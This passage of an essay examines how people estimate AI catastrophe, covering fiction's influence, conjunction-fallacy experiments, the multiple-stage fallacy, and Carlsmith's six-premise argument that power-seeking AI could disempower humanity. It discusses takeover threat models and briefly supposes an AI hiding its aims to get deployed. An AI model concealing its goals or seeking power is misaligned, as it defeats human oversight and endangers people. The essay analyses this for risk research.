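Some writers consult scientists. Suppose a studio made only those AI films whose plots researchers found credible. If the researchers would approve 60% of the plots that later come true and 30% of those that don't, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 2, and it should raise a reader's estimate that a plot will come true from 10% to 18.2%. This works only if the researchers can tell which plots are more likely to come true, and they disagree with one another about AGI. The studio also has to follow their advice, and films can stray far from the science, as *The Day After Tomorrow*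 did.

A good record of past predictions would be another reason to give fiction some weight. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) calls science fiction's record "formidable", citing Arthur C. Clarke's prediction of something like the iPad, Asimov's of online education and Douglas Adams's of ebooks. But a list of successes leaves out the failures, and five correct predictions would be unimpressive if writers had made several thousand. Asimov himself denied having any gift for prophecy. Big Issue reports that he wrote a story predicting that nobody would climb Everest, which was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit.

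Engineers may also build what they have read about. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes science fiction as a source of ideas for several generations of scientists and engineers. If the genre draws talented people into AI research, it makes AGI somewhat more likely. It could make catastrophe either more or less likely, because a frightening story may also lead people to take precautions. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that after a comet struck Jupiter and two disaster films came out in the 1990s, a programme to prepare for asteroid impacts won lasting political support in the United States.

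The sceptics describe the opposite influence. Newport thinks belief in superintelligence makes AI companies reckless, and he blames it for the experiments behind the Hugging Face attack. Cegłowski complained in 2016 of "AI cosplay", in which people in Silicon Valley behave like the scheming machines they imagine. If they are right, stories about superintelligence could contribute to real harm even if superintelligence never arrives. The popularity of the stories would then be a reason for slightly more concern about harms of that kind.

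The best reason to give less credence to a forecast that resembles a film is that the forecaster may have borrowed the plot from fiction. Grba finds Bostrom's work full of "science-fictional tropes". But it is hard to trace who borrowed from whom. Vinge, for example, was both a computer scientist and a novelist. In the 1960s, about two decades before *The Terminator*, the mathematician Jack Good described machines that improve themselves. He cannot have taken the idea from that film, though he may have come across it in older fiction.

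Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a probability of 5.3%, then hears a forecaster predict it. The reader assumes the forecaster has studied the matter, gives the prediction a likelihood ratio of 2, and moves up to 10%. Later the forecaster admits to having copied the prediction from a film. The prediction is now no better evidence than the film was, so the reader should return to 5.3%, which in effect gives the admission a likelihood ratio of 0.5. To go lower, the reader would need evidence against the catastrophe itself, such as a good technical reason to think that AI systems cannot improve themselves.

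## Experiments on how people judge chains of events

A forecast can gain credibility from its plot even if it doesn't resemble a film. Scenario writers explain how each event leads to the next, and readers may find that sequence easier to believe than the outcome alone. But each added event can only lower the probability of the whole scenario. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people handle this conflict, mostly with short questions about invented people, world events and games of chance.

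### The Linda problem

The best-known of these questions is about a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which was more probable:

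- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Most of the students (85%) judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and 4 of those 5 were feminists, the probability would be 5% for bank teller and 4% for feminist bank teller. Judging a combination more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

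Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by asking how well each statement fits Linda. In a version with eight statements, some students ranked them by probability and others by how closely Linda resembled the typical person each statement describes. The two sets of average ranks correlated at 0.98. When the researchers removed the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

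Knowing statistics helped in some versions but not in others. Doctoral students in decision science had taken several advanced courses in probability, yet 85% made the error when the two statements were mixed in with six others. When graduate students with statistical training rated just the two statements on a scale, 36% made the error.

### A diplomatic break, with and without an invasion

The same error appears in forecasts of world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations would both happen that year.

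Participants chose from nine values, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination therefore received more than three times the probability, even though any year with both events is also a year with a suspension.

Other pairs of questions produced smaller gaps. The forecasters' study also included the question about oil, and 245 students answered the one about a flood.

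| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the oil question had a smaller effect than the Poland question because a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. On this view, naming a cause raises an event's perceived likelihood most when readers would not have thought of that cause themselves.

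The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but the results don't show which was wrong. The invasion may have made an unlikely story too convincing, or the people asked only about a suspension may have answered too low because they could not think of how it might happen. A reader who gives 6% to a detailed AI takeover and 4% to an AI catastrophe of any kind has made a mistake, but could satisfy the rule by either lowering the 6% or raising the 4%.

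### Why a cause makes a story convincing

An added detail makes an event seem more likely only if it explains something. Tversky and Kahneman told students about Mr. P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. 23% ranked the option that he had killed an employee above the option that he was a drug addict. When the first option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The motive ruled out killings for revenge or in self-defence, but it gave the students a reason for the crime.

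In another problem, 58% of students thought that a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the researchers changed the question so that the person over 55 was a second, unrelated man. The separate facts were as probable as before, so about half of the errors seem to have depended on the link between age and heart attacks.

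One explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an invasion of Poland at 1%, and the chance of a break in relations if the invasion happens at 30%. The chance of both is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%. A forecaster who starts from 30% and adjusts downwards may stop well above 0.3%.

Answering the wrong question does not fully explain the error, though. In a related survey problem, students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Others, asked the conditional question of what share of men over 55 had had one, said 59%. The first group's estimates were too high, but well below the second group's.

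An author can have good reasons to make a forecast specific, even though the added detail makes it less likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though the wider range is more likely to be correct. A scenario that names a year and a mechanism gives readers something to check and prepare for. Readers are mistaken if they treat that usefulness as a reason to think the scenario more probable.

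Tversky and Kahneman's results are compatible with the earlier experiments on stories, in which detail seemed to give people something to reject. Ashkinaze and colleagues found this effect with a fixed 14-month wait for a specialist, and some British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* could not accept a world that froze in a day. The invasion of Poland explained the diplomatic break, whereas the exact length of the wait explained nothing and the sudden freeze clashed with what viewers knew about weather. Tversky and Kahneman also found that clashing details lower estimates. People thought it less probable that a man was bored by music and also played jazz than that either fact was true.

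### Seven steps and seven chances

People also misjudge combinations when they know the exact probability of each part. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets on games of chance. One bet paid out if a player drew a red marble from a bag in which half were red, a 50% chance. Another required seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red. A third required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. Players put each marble back before drawing again, so the probabilities are

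seven reds in a row: 0.9^7 = 0.48

at least one red: 1 − 0.9^7 = 0.52

The second calculation works because the only way to lose is to draw seven marbles that are not red, each with a 90% chance.

Most people preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to the 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the bet on at least one red in seven draws. They chose the less likely bet both times. Bar-Hillel argues that people's estimates for the whole stay too close to the probability of one part, so a 90% chance on each draw makes seven reds in a row look likely, and a 10% chance on each draw makes even one red in seven look unlikely.

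AGI forecasts can have either structure. A detailed takeover story needs every step to happen, so seven steps at 90% each give it about a 48% chance. A disjunctive risk can happen by any of several routes, so seven routes at 10% each give it about a 52% chance. A reader could therefore overestimate the chance of one particular takeover and underestimate the chance of a takeover by any route. Hopeful forecasts have these structures too. A plan to keep AI safe may need every safeguard to work, while one success among many research programmes might be enough to cure a disease.

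Unlike draws from a bag, the steps in a real scenario depend on one another. The 48% is correct only if each step has a 90% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened. Someone who judges each step by itself may get too low a product, because one success often makes the next more likely. Assigning too low a probability to each of many stages is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Routes to a catastrophe can also be linked. If seven routes all depend on the same flaw in how companies train AI, they may succeed or fail together, and the overall chance of catastrophe could be as low as 10%.

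People can also underrate a broad category without doing any arithmetic. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1992), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, gave participants short descriptions of individuals and asked them to rank seven categories. Participants sometimes judged a narrow category more probable than a broader one that contained it, much as someone might think a bookish student is more likely to be studying literature than any humanities subject at all.

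### Imagining one future and listing several

Picturing a single event can also make it seem more probable, as Carroll found with the 1976 presidential election. In 1982, Gregory and colleagues tested events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later. The subscriptions are weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more probable, because subscribing is a choice and picturing the benefits may simply have made people want the service.

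An AI takeover is much further from ordinary experience than an election or a cable subscription. The Budapest students could very easily picture scenes from films about robot takeovers, but many trusted those images less once they noticed that the images came from films. Nobody had given Carroll's students a similar reason to distrust what they imagined.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes a related problem in experts. In scenario exercises, Tetlock had experts break possible futures down into more specific ones and consider how each might come about. The probabilities they then gave to the alternatives added up to more than 1, which is impossible if only one of them can happen.

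Suppose an expert thinks a country has a 70% chance of staying united and a 30% chance of splitting. The expert then considers three ways it might stay united, giving them 30%, 25% and 20%, and two ways it might split, giving them 25% each. Each figure may seem reasonable, but the total is 125%. Dividing every figure by 1.25 brings the total back to 100% but puts the chance of a split at 40%, up from 30%, though the expert may have learned nothing new about the country.

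CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, summarises the book as showing that open-mindedness risks this confusion, even though open-minded experts were better forecasters overall. The economist Jason Collins, in a summary also titled *Expert Political judgment*, reports that when events surprised the open-minded "foxes", who draw on many ideas, they changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount the evidence warranted. The "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, changed theirs by 19%. Willingness to take new possibilities seriously probably helps people respond to evidence, but it can do harm when someone presents one detailed possibility after another.

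Someone who reads five AGI scenarios could make the same mistake by giving each a modest-seeming probability of 30%. If no two of them can both happen, their probabilities can't total more than 100%, but these total 150%. A skeptic who finds several different accounts of how AI progress will stall equally convincing should check the total too. Both also need to leave some probability for futures that nobody has written about.

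### Do these experiments show a real error?

Critics have argued that the Linda problem tests how people understand language rather than how they reason. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, neither option includes the other, so choosing the feminist bank teller doesn't violate any rule of probability.

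Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by rewording the simpler statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. The error rate fell, but only to 57%. They also gave doctors a similar problem about which symptoms a patient would have. On average, 91% ranked a combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more likely than the untypical one alone. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had interpreted a symptom listed by itself, 60 said they had assumed the patient might have others too.

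Showing the statements to separate groups is a better safeguard, because people who never see the feminist option have no reason to read "bank teller" as excluding feminists. Yudkowsky makes this point in a passage quoted in Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. He adds that the answer would be wrong even under that reading, because most bank tellers who once protested against nuclear power are probably not active feminists, so "a bank teller and not a feminist" should still rank above "a feminist bank teller".

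*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) replicated the error in separate groups with 2,058 American adults, who each rated one version on a scale from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable). The average was 2.43 for the bank teller and 3.38 for the feminist bank teller. When the same people rated the same version again later, the averages were 2.52 and 3.35.

Another objection is that people may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense, and that they do better when a question asks for numbers of people, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves found. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, 65% of students made the error. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did, and only 11% did among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

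The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that counting people would remove the error if the wording was clear enough, because "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone in either group. In 2001, he and Kahneman tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They compared that phrase with "bank tellers and are feminists". The results were mixed, so Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people in separate groups. Out of 100 people like Linda, participants estimated on average that

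- 9.9 were bank tellers
- 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists"
- 19.6 were "bank tellers and are feminists"

The clearer wording made no detectable difference, and the error persisted when participants estimated counts. The same participants also read about James, the rebellious son of a musician and a painter. They estimated that 18.4 in 100 people like him were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the rule. A description that suggests one part of a combination therefore does not always produce the error.

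Counting probably helped Tversky and Kahneman's students because each student estimated both numbers and could notice that one group contained the other. Chandrashekar's participants each saw only one description, so they had nothing to compare it with. Readers of a published scenario are usually in the same position, since they see the detailed story and nobody asks them about the broader outcome.

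Reasoning aloud, payment for correct answers and discussion can each reduce the error. In one of three studies in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026), adults who reasoned aloud made fewer errors about descriptions of people, but no fewer in a game with known numbers of poker chips. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) pooled studies with 3,276 participants and found that payment had a small effect, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 1.40. If half of an unpaid group answered correctly, about 58% of a paid group would. Discussion seems to help more. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that error rates fell dramatically when people could consult each other, especially when groups grew from two to three.

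Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages do not show how often people make such errors in daily life. The objections weaken the idea that people cannot understand the rule, but they do much less to explain the results from separate groups, where nobody had the chance to apply it.

### Applying the results to AGI scenarios

None of these experiments involved AGI. The one with the forecasters comes closest, because professionals judged rare political events linked by a cause. Its result should apply to someone who reads a single short AGI scenario containing a cause they had not considered. This includes sceptical scenarios. For example, "A war cuts off the supply of chips and AI progress stops for ten years" could easily seem more probable than "AI progress stops for ten years".

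The effect of long scenarios is less clear. The forecasters judged two events in one sentence, whereas a published scenario may describe dozens over many pages. More steps give the author more chances to explain the outcome, but they give readers more chances to find a step they don't believe. Bar-Hillel's results should apply when an author states a probability for every step, though people in that experiment could trust the numbers and readers of an AGI forecast may not. Discussion may also prevent fewer errors here than in the Linda problem, which has a correct answer that one member of a group can explain to the others.

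Films could change the effect of an added cause. If *The Terminator* has already given people a picture of how AI might kill them, mentioning a robot war should add little, just as higher prices added little to the question about oil. An AI-designed disease might add more, because fewer people would have thought of it. An experiment could test this by asking separate groups about the probability of

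- AI causing at least a billion deaths by 2050
- AI starting a robot war that causes at least a billion deaths by 2050
- AI designing a disease that causes at least a billion deaths by 2050

Under the rule, any single route can be no more probable than the outcome as a whole, so a low estimate for the robot war would not show that people had dismissed it as a film plot. The researchers would also need to ask the robot-war and disease groups how likely AI is to cause a billion deaths by any route. If the robot-war group gave a lower answer than the group asked only about the deaths, mentioning the robot war would have made the whole danger less believable.

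## Carlsmith's six premises and the dispute over multiplying probabilities

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can try to avoid it by breaking a scenario into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. The result is often much lower than they would have guessed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a calculation like this against the forecast *AI 2027*, but people who worry about AI make such calculations too. Critics reply that the method can make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen.

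In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) applied the method to the fear that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk. The report presents the scenario as an argument instead of a story, with no characters or named companies and no date except the 2070 deadline. The argument has six premises, which expand on the two that skluug found in *The Terminator*.

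### Six premises and a total of about 5%

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. In plain words, the premises are:

| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
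| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would do so but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
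| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

The figures in the middle column are easy to misread because they depend on the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith thought there was a 65% chance that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power if the first three premises were true. His estimates give a 13.5% chance that all four are true.

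Carlsmith gave reasons for most of the numbers. He doubted the incentives a little because collections of specialised programs might do the work instead. He was least sure how hard it would be to build AI that does not seek power. He thought an AI might hide its aims to get people to use it, but that people would be looking for that. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than humanity losing control of the world. But many precautions would already have failed by the time such damage occurred, so he put the chance of it growing into a complete loss of power at 40%.

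Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the combined probability. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Small changes to the probabilities of several premises can change the result a lot. Six premises at 61% each give about 5%, six at 46% give 1%, and six at 86% give 40%.

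In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. The note does not give new figures for the separate premises, but moderate increases in several of them could have doubled the total. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. Carlsmith also invites readers with different forecasts of AI progress to replace his first number. Someone who is now certain, given the large advances in AI since 2021, that such systems will be possible by 2070 would get 7.9% by multiplying his other five figures.

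Although the premises form a chain, each is broad. The fifth is true whether AI systems gain power by paying people, manipulating politics or developing weapons, whereas a novelist would have to choose among them. The 5% estimate therefore covers many possible stories, and comparing it with the probability of a single detailed plot would be a mistake.

Even so, the argument felt to Carlsmith like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future of this type are usually wrong. This resembles dismissing a forecast because it sounds like a film, but it has a better basis, since if nearly all past forecasts of this type had failed, that would be evidence against a new one. Carlsmith did not try to count them. He also noted that he had mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who already worried about it, which could have raised his estimates.

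### Silver's six stages for Trump

The standard example of multiplication going wrong comes from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", on Donald Trump's chances of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one:

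0.5^6 = 0.016, or about 2%

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four. If Silver's figures for the last two had still applied, Trump's chance of winning the nomination would have been 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump went on to win.

Yudkowsky used the example that year to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepted that a low probability might have been reasonable in 2015, and one surprising result cannot show that 2% was wrong. He objected to the 25%, because if Trump had already passed four of the stages, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and the last two should have looked easier.

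The size of this effect can be surprising. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race begins, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing each stage taken alone, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 = 0.27, or 27%

After four wins, the forecaster should be almost sure the candidate is strong and give them about a 90% chance of winning the next stage. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining four surprising wins changes their minds less than seeing them would.

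The comparison with the markets is slightly unfair to Silver, because by March traders knew how much Trump had won by and who was left in the race, not just that he had passed four stages. Silver could also have avoided the error and kept his original total of about 2% by giving Trump a 40% chance at each of the first four stages and a 75% chance of passing the last two together.

Yudkowsky's next complaint is that people shrink from high probabilities. Most of us feel presumptuous saying 95% or 99% about the future, so we say 80%. With one event this matters little, but with ten stages the totals are

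- 11% if each stage gets 80%
- 35% if each gets 90%
- 60% if each gets 95%
- 90% if each gets 99%

Someone who gives every stage a cautious-sounding 80% therefore ends up very confident that the outcome won't happen. A sceptic can lower the final probability further by adding stages. Yudkowsky points out that the market's figure for Trump implied roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. Without the market, anyone suggesting those numbers would have sounded overconfident.

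The remaining fault is to ignore other routes to the same outcome. The full probability is

P(outcome) = P(outcome by the listed stages) + P(outcome by any other route)

and the product covers only the first term. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much for Silver. The later Arbital entry adds that Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth hardly existed as a separate obstacle.

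### Is multiplying itself a fallacy?

Besides listing three mistakes, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to. As an "egregious" example he gave Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier. He said he had wanted cryonics to work and grew more doubtful only after doing the calculation. He asked to see more cases in which the method had helped or misled people before anyone called it a fallacy.

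A reader of the exchange defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make research on revival more likely. Kaufman would have had to make such adjustments for about 30 probabilities, and he could easily have missed some.

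Other readers thought the name was part of the problem, since it lets people call a list of stages a fallacy without finding a mistake in it. One comment quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters used the method "all the time". That is one person's memory. Tournament questions also usually have answers within a year or so, so forecasters can learn when their estimates for the steps are too pessimistic, but they can't get that feedback on a forecast for 2070 in time to use it.

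Multiplying probabilities is valid for any number of events, even closely connected ones, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier events. If the product is wrong, either one of the probabilities is wrong or the outcome could have happened without all the stages. A critic who alleges a "multiple-stage fallacy" still has to show which of these errors occurred.

### Restating the argument with fewer premises

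Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's objection and listed much the same three worries in his report. He replied that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too". A person who says there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover may have forgotten that companies would have to deploy the dangerous systems and that governments would have to fail to stop them. Some outcomes do need many things to happen, and a bias in one way of estimating does not show that another way is better.

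As a partial check, he added an appendix with a three-premise version:

- Such AI systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%).
- The unsafe ones take power from humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The probabilities in the shorter version multiply to 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The figure should be slightly higher than the 5.1% from six premises, because the shorter version drops some requirements, such as strong incentives, and so covers every case the longer one does and some others. The difference is tiny compared with his range of 1% to 40%. But merging steps lowered the total slightly, whereas Yudkowsky's objection would predict an increase.

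This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because Carlsmith had grown used to thinking in six steps and tried to make his answers consistent. The appendix also reverses the premises, so that a reader estimates the chance that things go well at each point. He gives 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, which are the original figures subtracted from 100%. He acknowledges that none of this does much to remove bias.

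A stronger test would borrow a method from research on the Linda problem and give each version to a separate group of experts. One group would estimate six premises, another three, and another only the final outcome. If the six-premise group arrived at the lowest overall probability, either the extra steps lowered it or the other groups overlooked how much has to happen. To help separate these explanations, the researchers could, for example, ask the six-premise group whether they had thought of any route that the premises left out.

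Carlsmith agrees that such routes exist. Someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of the listed abilities might seek power anyway. He therefore calls his product a lower bound and suggests adding "a percentage point or two". Adding so little to his 5.1% assumes that most catastrophes of this kind would satisfy all six premises (84% of them if the total is 6.1%, 72% if it is 7.1%). A reader who puts that share at only half would double his estimate to 10.2%.

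Splitting the argument into premises also helps people find where they disagree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and marks the ones it examines. Two people who put the total probability at 5% and 30% can compare their views premise by premise, and may find that they differ only about whether companies would use an AI they did not trust.

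### Counting the ways to fail

Carlsmith's model of the risk is conjunctive, because it multiplies the probabilities of premises that must all be true. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this framing may lead people to estimates that are too low. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, whereas the reviewer would ask what has to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer compares this objection to a concern of Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as disjunctive.

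Ten moderate-sounding estimates can imply a low or a high risk, depending on whether they describe steps to catastrophe or steps to safety. If a catastrophe needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance, its probability is 11%. But if lasting safety needs ten things to go right, with the same chance for each, the probability of safety is 11% and that of failure is 89%.

Lists of dangers can therefore inflate a risk in the same way that lists of requirements can shrink it. Suppose someone thinks of twenty ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, because anything lower would feel complacent. If the routes are independent, the total is

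1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%

If the right figure for each was 0.5%, the total should have been under 10%. The list may also contain the same danger twice. "AI designs a disease" and "AI kills people to stop them switching it off" could describe one event, in which case counting them separately makes the total too high.

People who call a risk disjunctive often leave out the numbers, which makes this error harder to catch. But a long list of dangers is not an error in itself, and neither is a long chain of premises. If the list and the chain cover the same possibilities, and each probability takes account of the others, they must give the same total, so working through a forecast in both forms is a useful check. If someone gets 5% from Carlsmith's premises and 60% from a list of dangers, at least one set of numbers is wrong, though the gap does not show which.

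### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

A recent exchange shows people on both sides using these arguments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog disputed this in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. (Alignment means getting an AI to have the aims that people want it to have.)

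The blogger lists five things that might prevent a catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed. The words in quotation marks are from his list, which Harms reproduces:

| What might prevent it | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "we won't build artificial superintelligent agents" | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| "alignment by default through doing enough reinforcement learning" | 70% | 30% | 27% |
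| "more sophisticated alignment methods" | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People shut the AI down after "near-misses" | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence "wouldn't be able to kill everyone" | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning here means rewarding an AI during training for behaviour that people like. The final figure of 2.6% is the blogger's probability that misaligned AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from humanity. He considers even 2.6% appalling, and compares the world's position to being in a car driven by a ten-year-old. His figure was about 2.3% until he raised the last failure rate from 70% to 80%, after learning that advanced AI models might soon run on a personal computer.

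His argument against the book does not depend on these exact numbers. Even if each of the five safeguards had a 90% chance of failing, he writes, the chance of all five failing would be only 59%. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky, who avoids giving a number, puts the probability of catastrophe at around 99% if someone builds strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. To reach 99% over the last four stages, the average chance of failure would have to be about 99.7%.

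A commenter objected that the blogger had combined the 90% figures as if they were independent, arguing that their errors would be correlated. The blogger doesn't have to assume independence, because each figure is supposed to take account of the earlier failures. But someone could use the commenter's point about correlation to defend near-certainty. If nobody understands how to align a superintelligence, that might make several safeguards fail together, and a figure of 99% for a later stage would no longer be strange.

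The blogger expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that people can make almost any event seem improbable with enough stages and "faux modesty" about each, but said he had explicitly assumed the earlier failures. He also said his case differed from Silver's, because Trump's early wins made the later ones likely, whereas he thinks an AI could be misaligned by default and people could still have a good chance of fixing it. People who ignore an argument's steps commit the conjunction fallacy, so errors are possible in both directions.

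Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thinks the blogger made all three mistakes Yudkowsky describes. His clearest evidence comes from the two alignment stages. To explain why more sophisticated methods would probably work, the blogger mentions that reinforcement learning can direct an AI's drives. But that stage assumes reinforcement learning has already failed, so using it as a reason for optimism counts the same evidence twice.

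An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose alignment has a one-in-three chance of being hard, and each of the two approaches has an 80% chance of failing if it is hard and a 5% chance if it isn't. Each approach then has a 30% chance of failing overall, as in the blogger's table. But if the default approach has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the other approach has a 72% chance of failing too. Replacing the second 30% with 72% raises the final figure from 2.6% to 6.2%.

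The blogger could have given both approaches 70% without making this mistake. He might have started at 90% for sophisticated methods and lowered that to 70% after imagining that the default ones fail, though the reasons he lists make this harder to believe.

Harms conceded on a related point that much of his section on alignment by default might fail. He had attacked one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a reader pointed out that the blogger was probably using that name for ordinary alignment methods in general. The charge of double counting still applies, because if the stage on default alignment already covers ordinary methods in general, its failure leaves fewer methods for the next stage.

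Harms also suggests merging the two alignment stages. Both approaches fail in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, so the combined chance of success is 91%. The product stays the same, but readers who accepted 70% twice may balk at 91%. Their reaction could mean that the blogger was too optimistic, or that the readers are reluctant to accept a high probability, the habit Yudkowsky warned about.

The blogger had defended his low figure by saying that taking "the outside view on each step" (judging it without a detailed theory) leaves a lot of uncertainty. Harms replies that this is how people end up with arbitrary middling numbers. He imagines asking whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable answer for that year. If they give the same answer for every year, they end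 up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, without having learned anything about AI. Careless estimates make the risk too high in this example, so Harms's criticism does not depend on wanting a higher number.

Harms names three routes that the list leaves out: people using AI to commit atrocities, a single rogue system with a weapon nobody can defend against, and a gradual loss of human influence. The blogger had partly covered these with an estimate, separate from his 2.6%, of about 8% that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. Quoting only the 2.6% makes him sound much less worried than he is.

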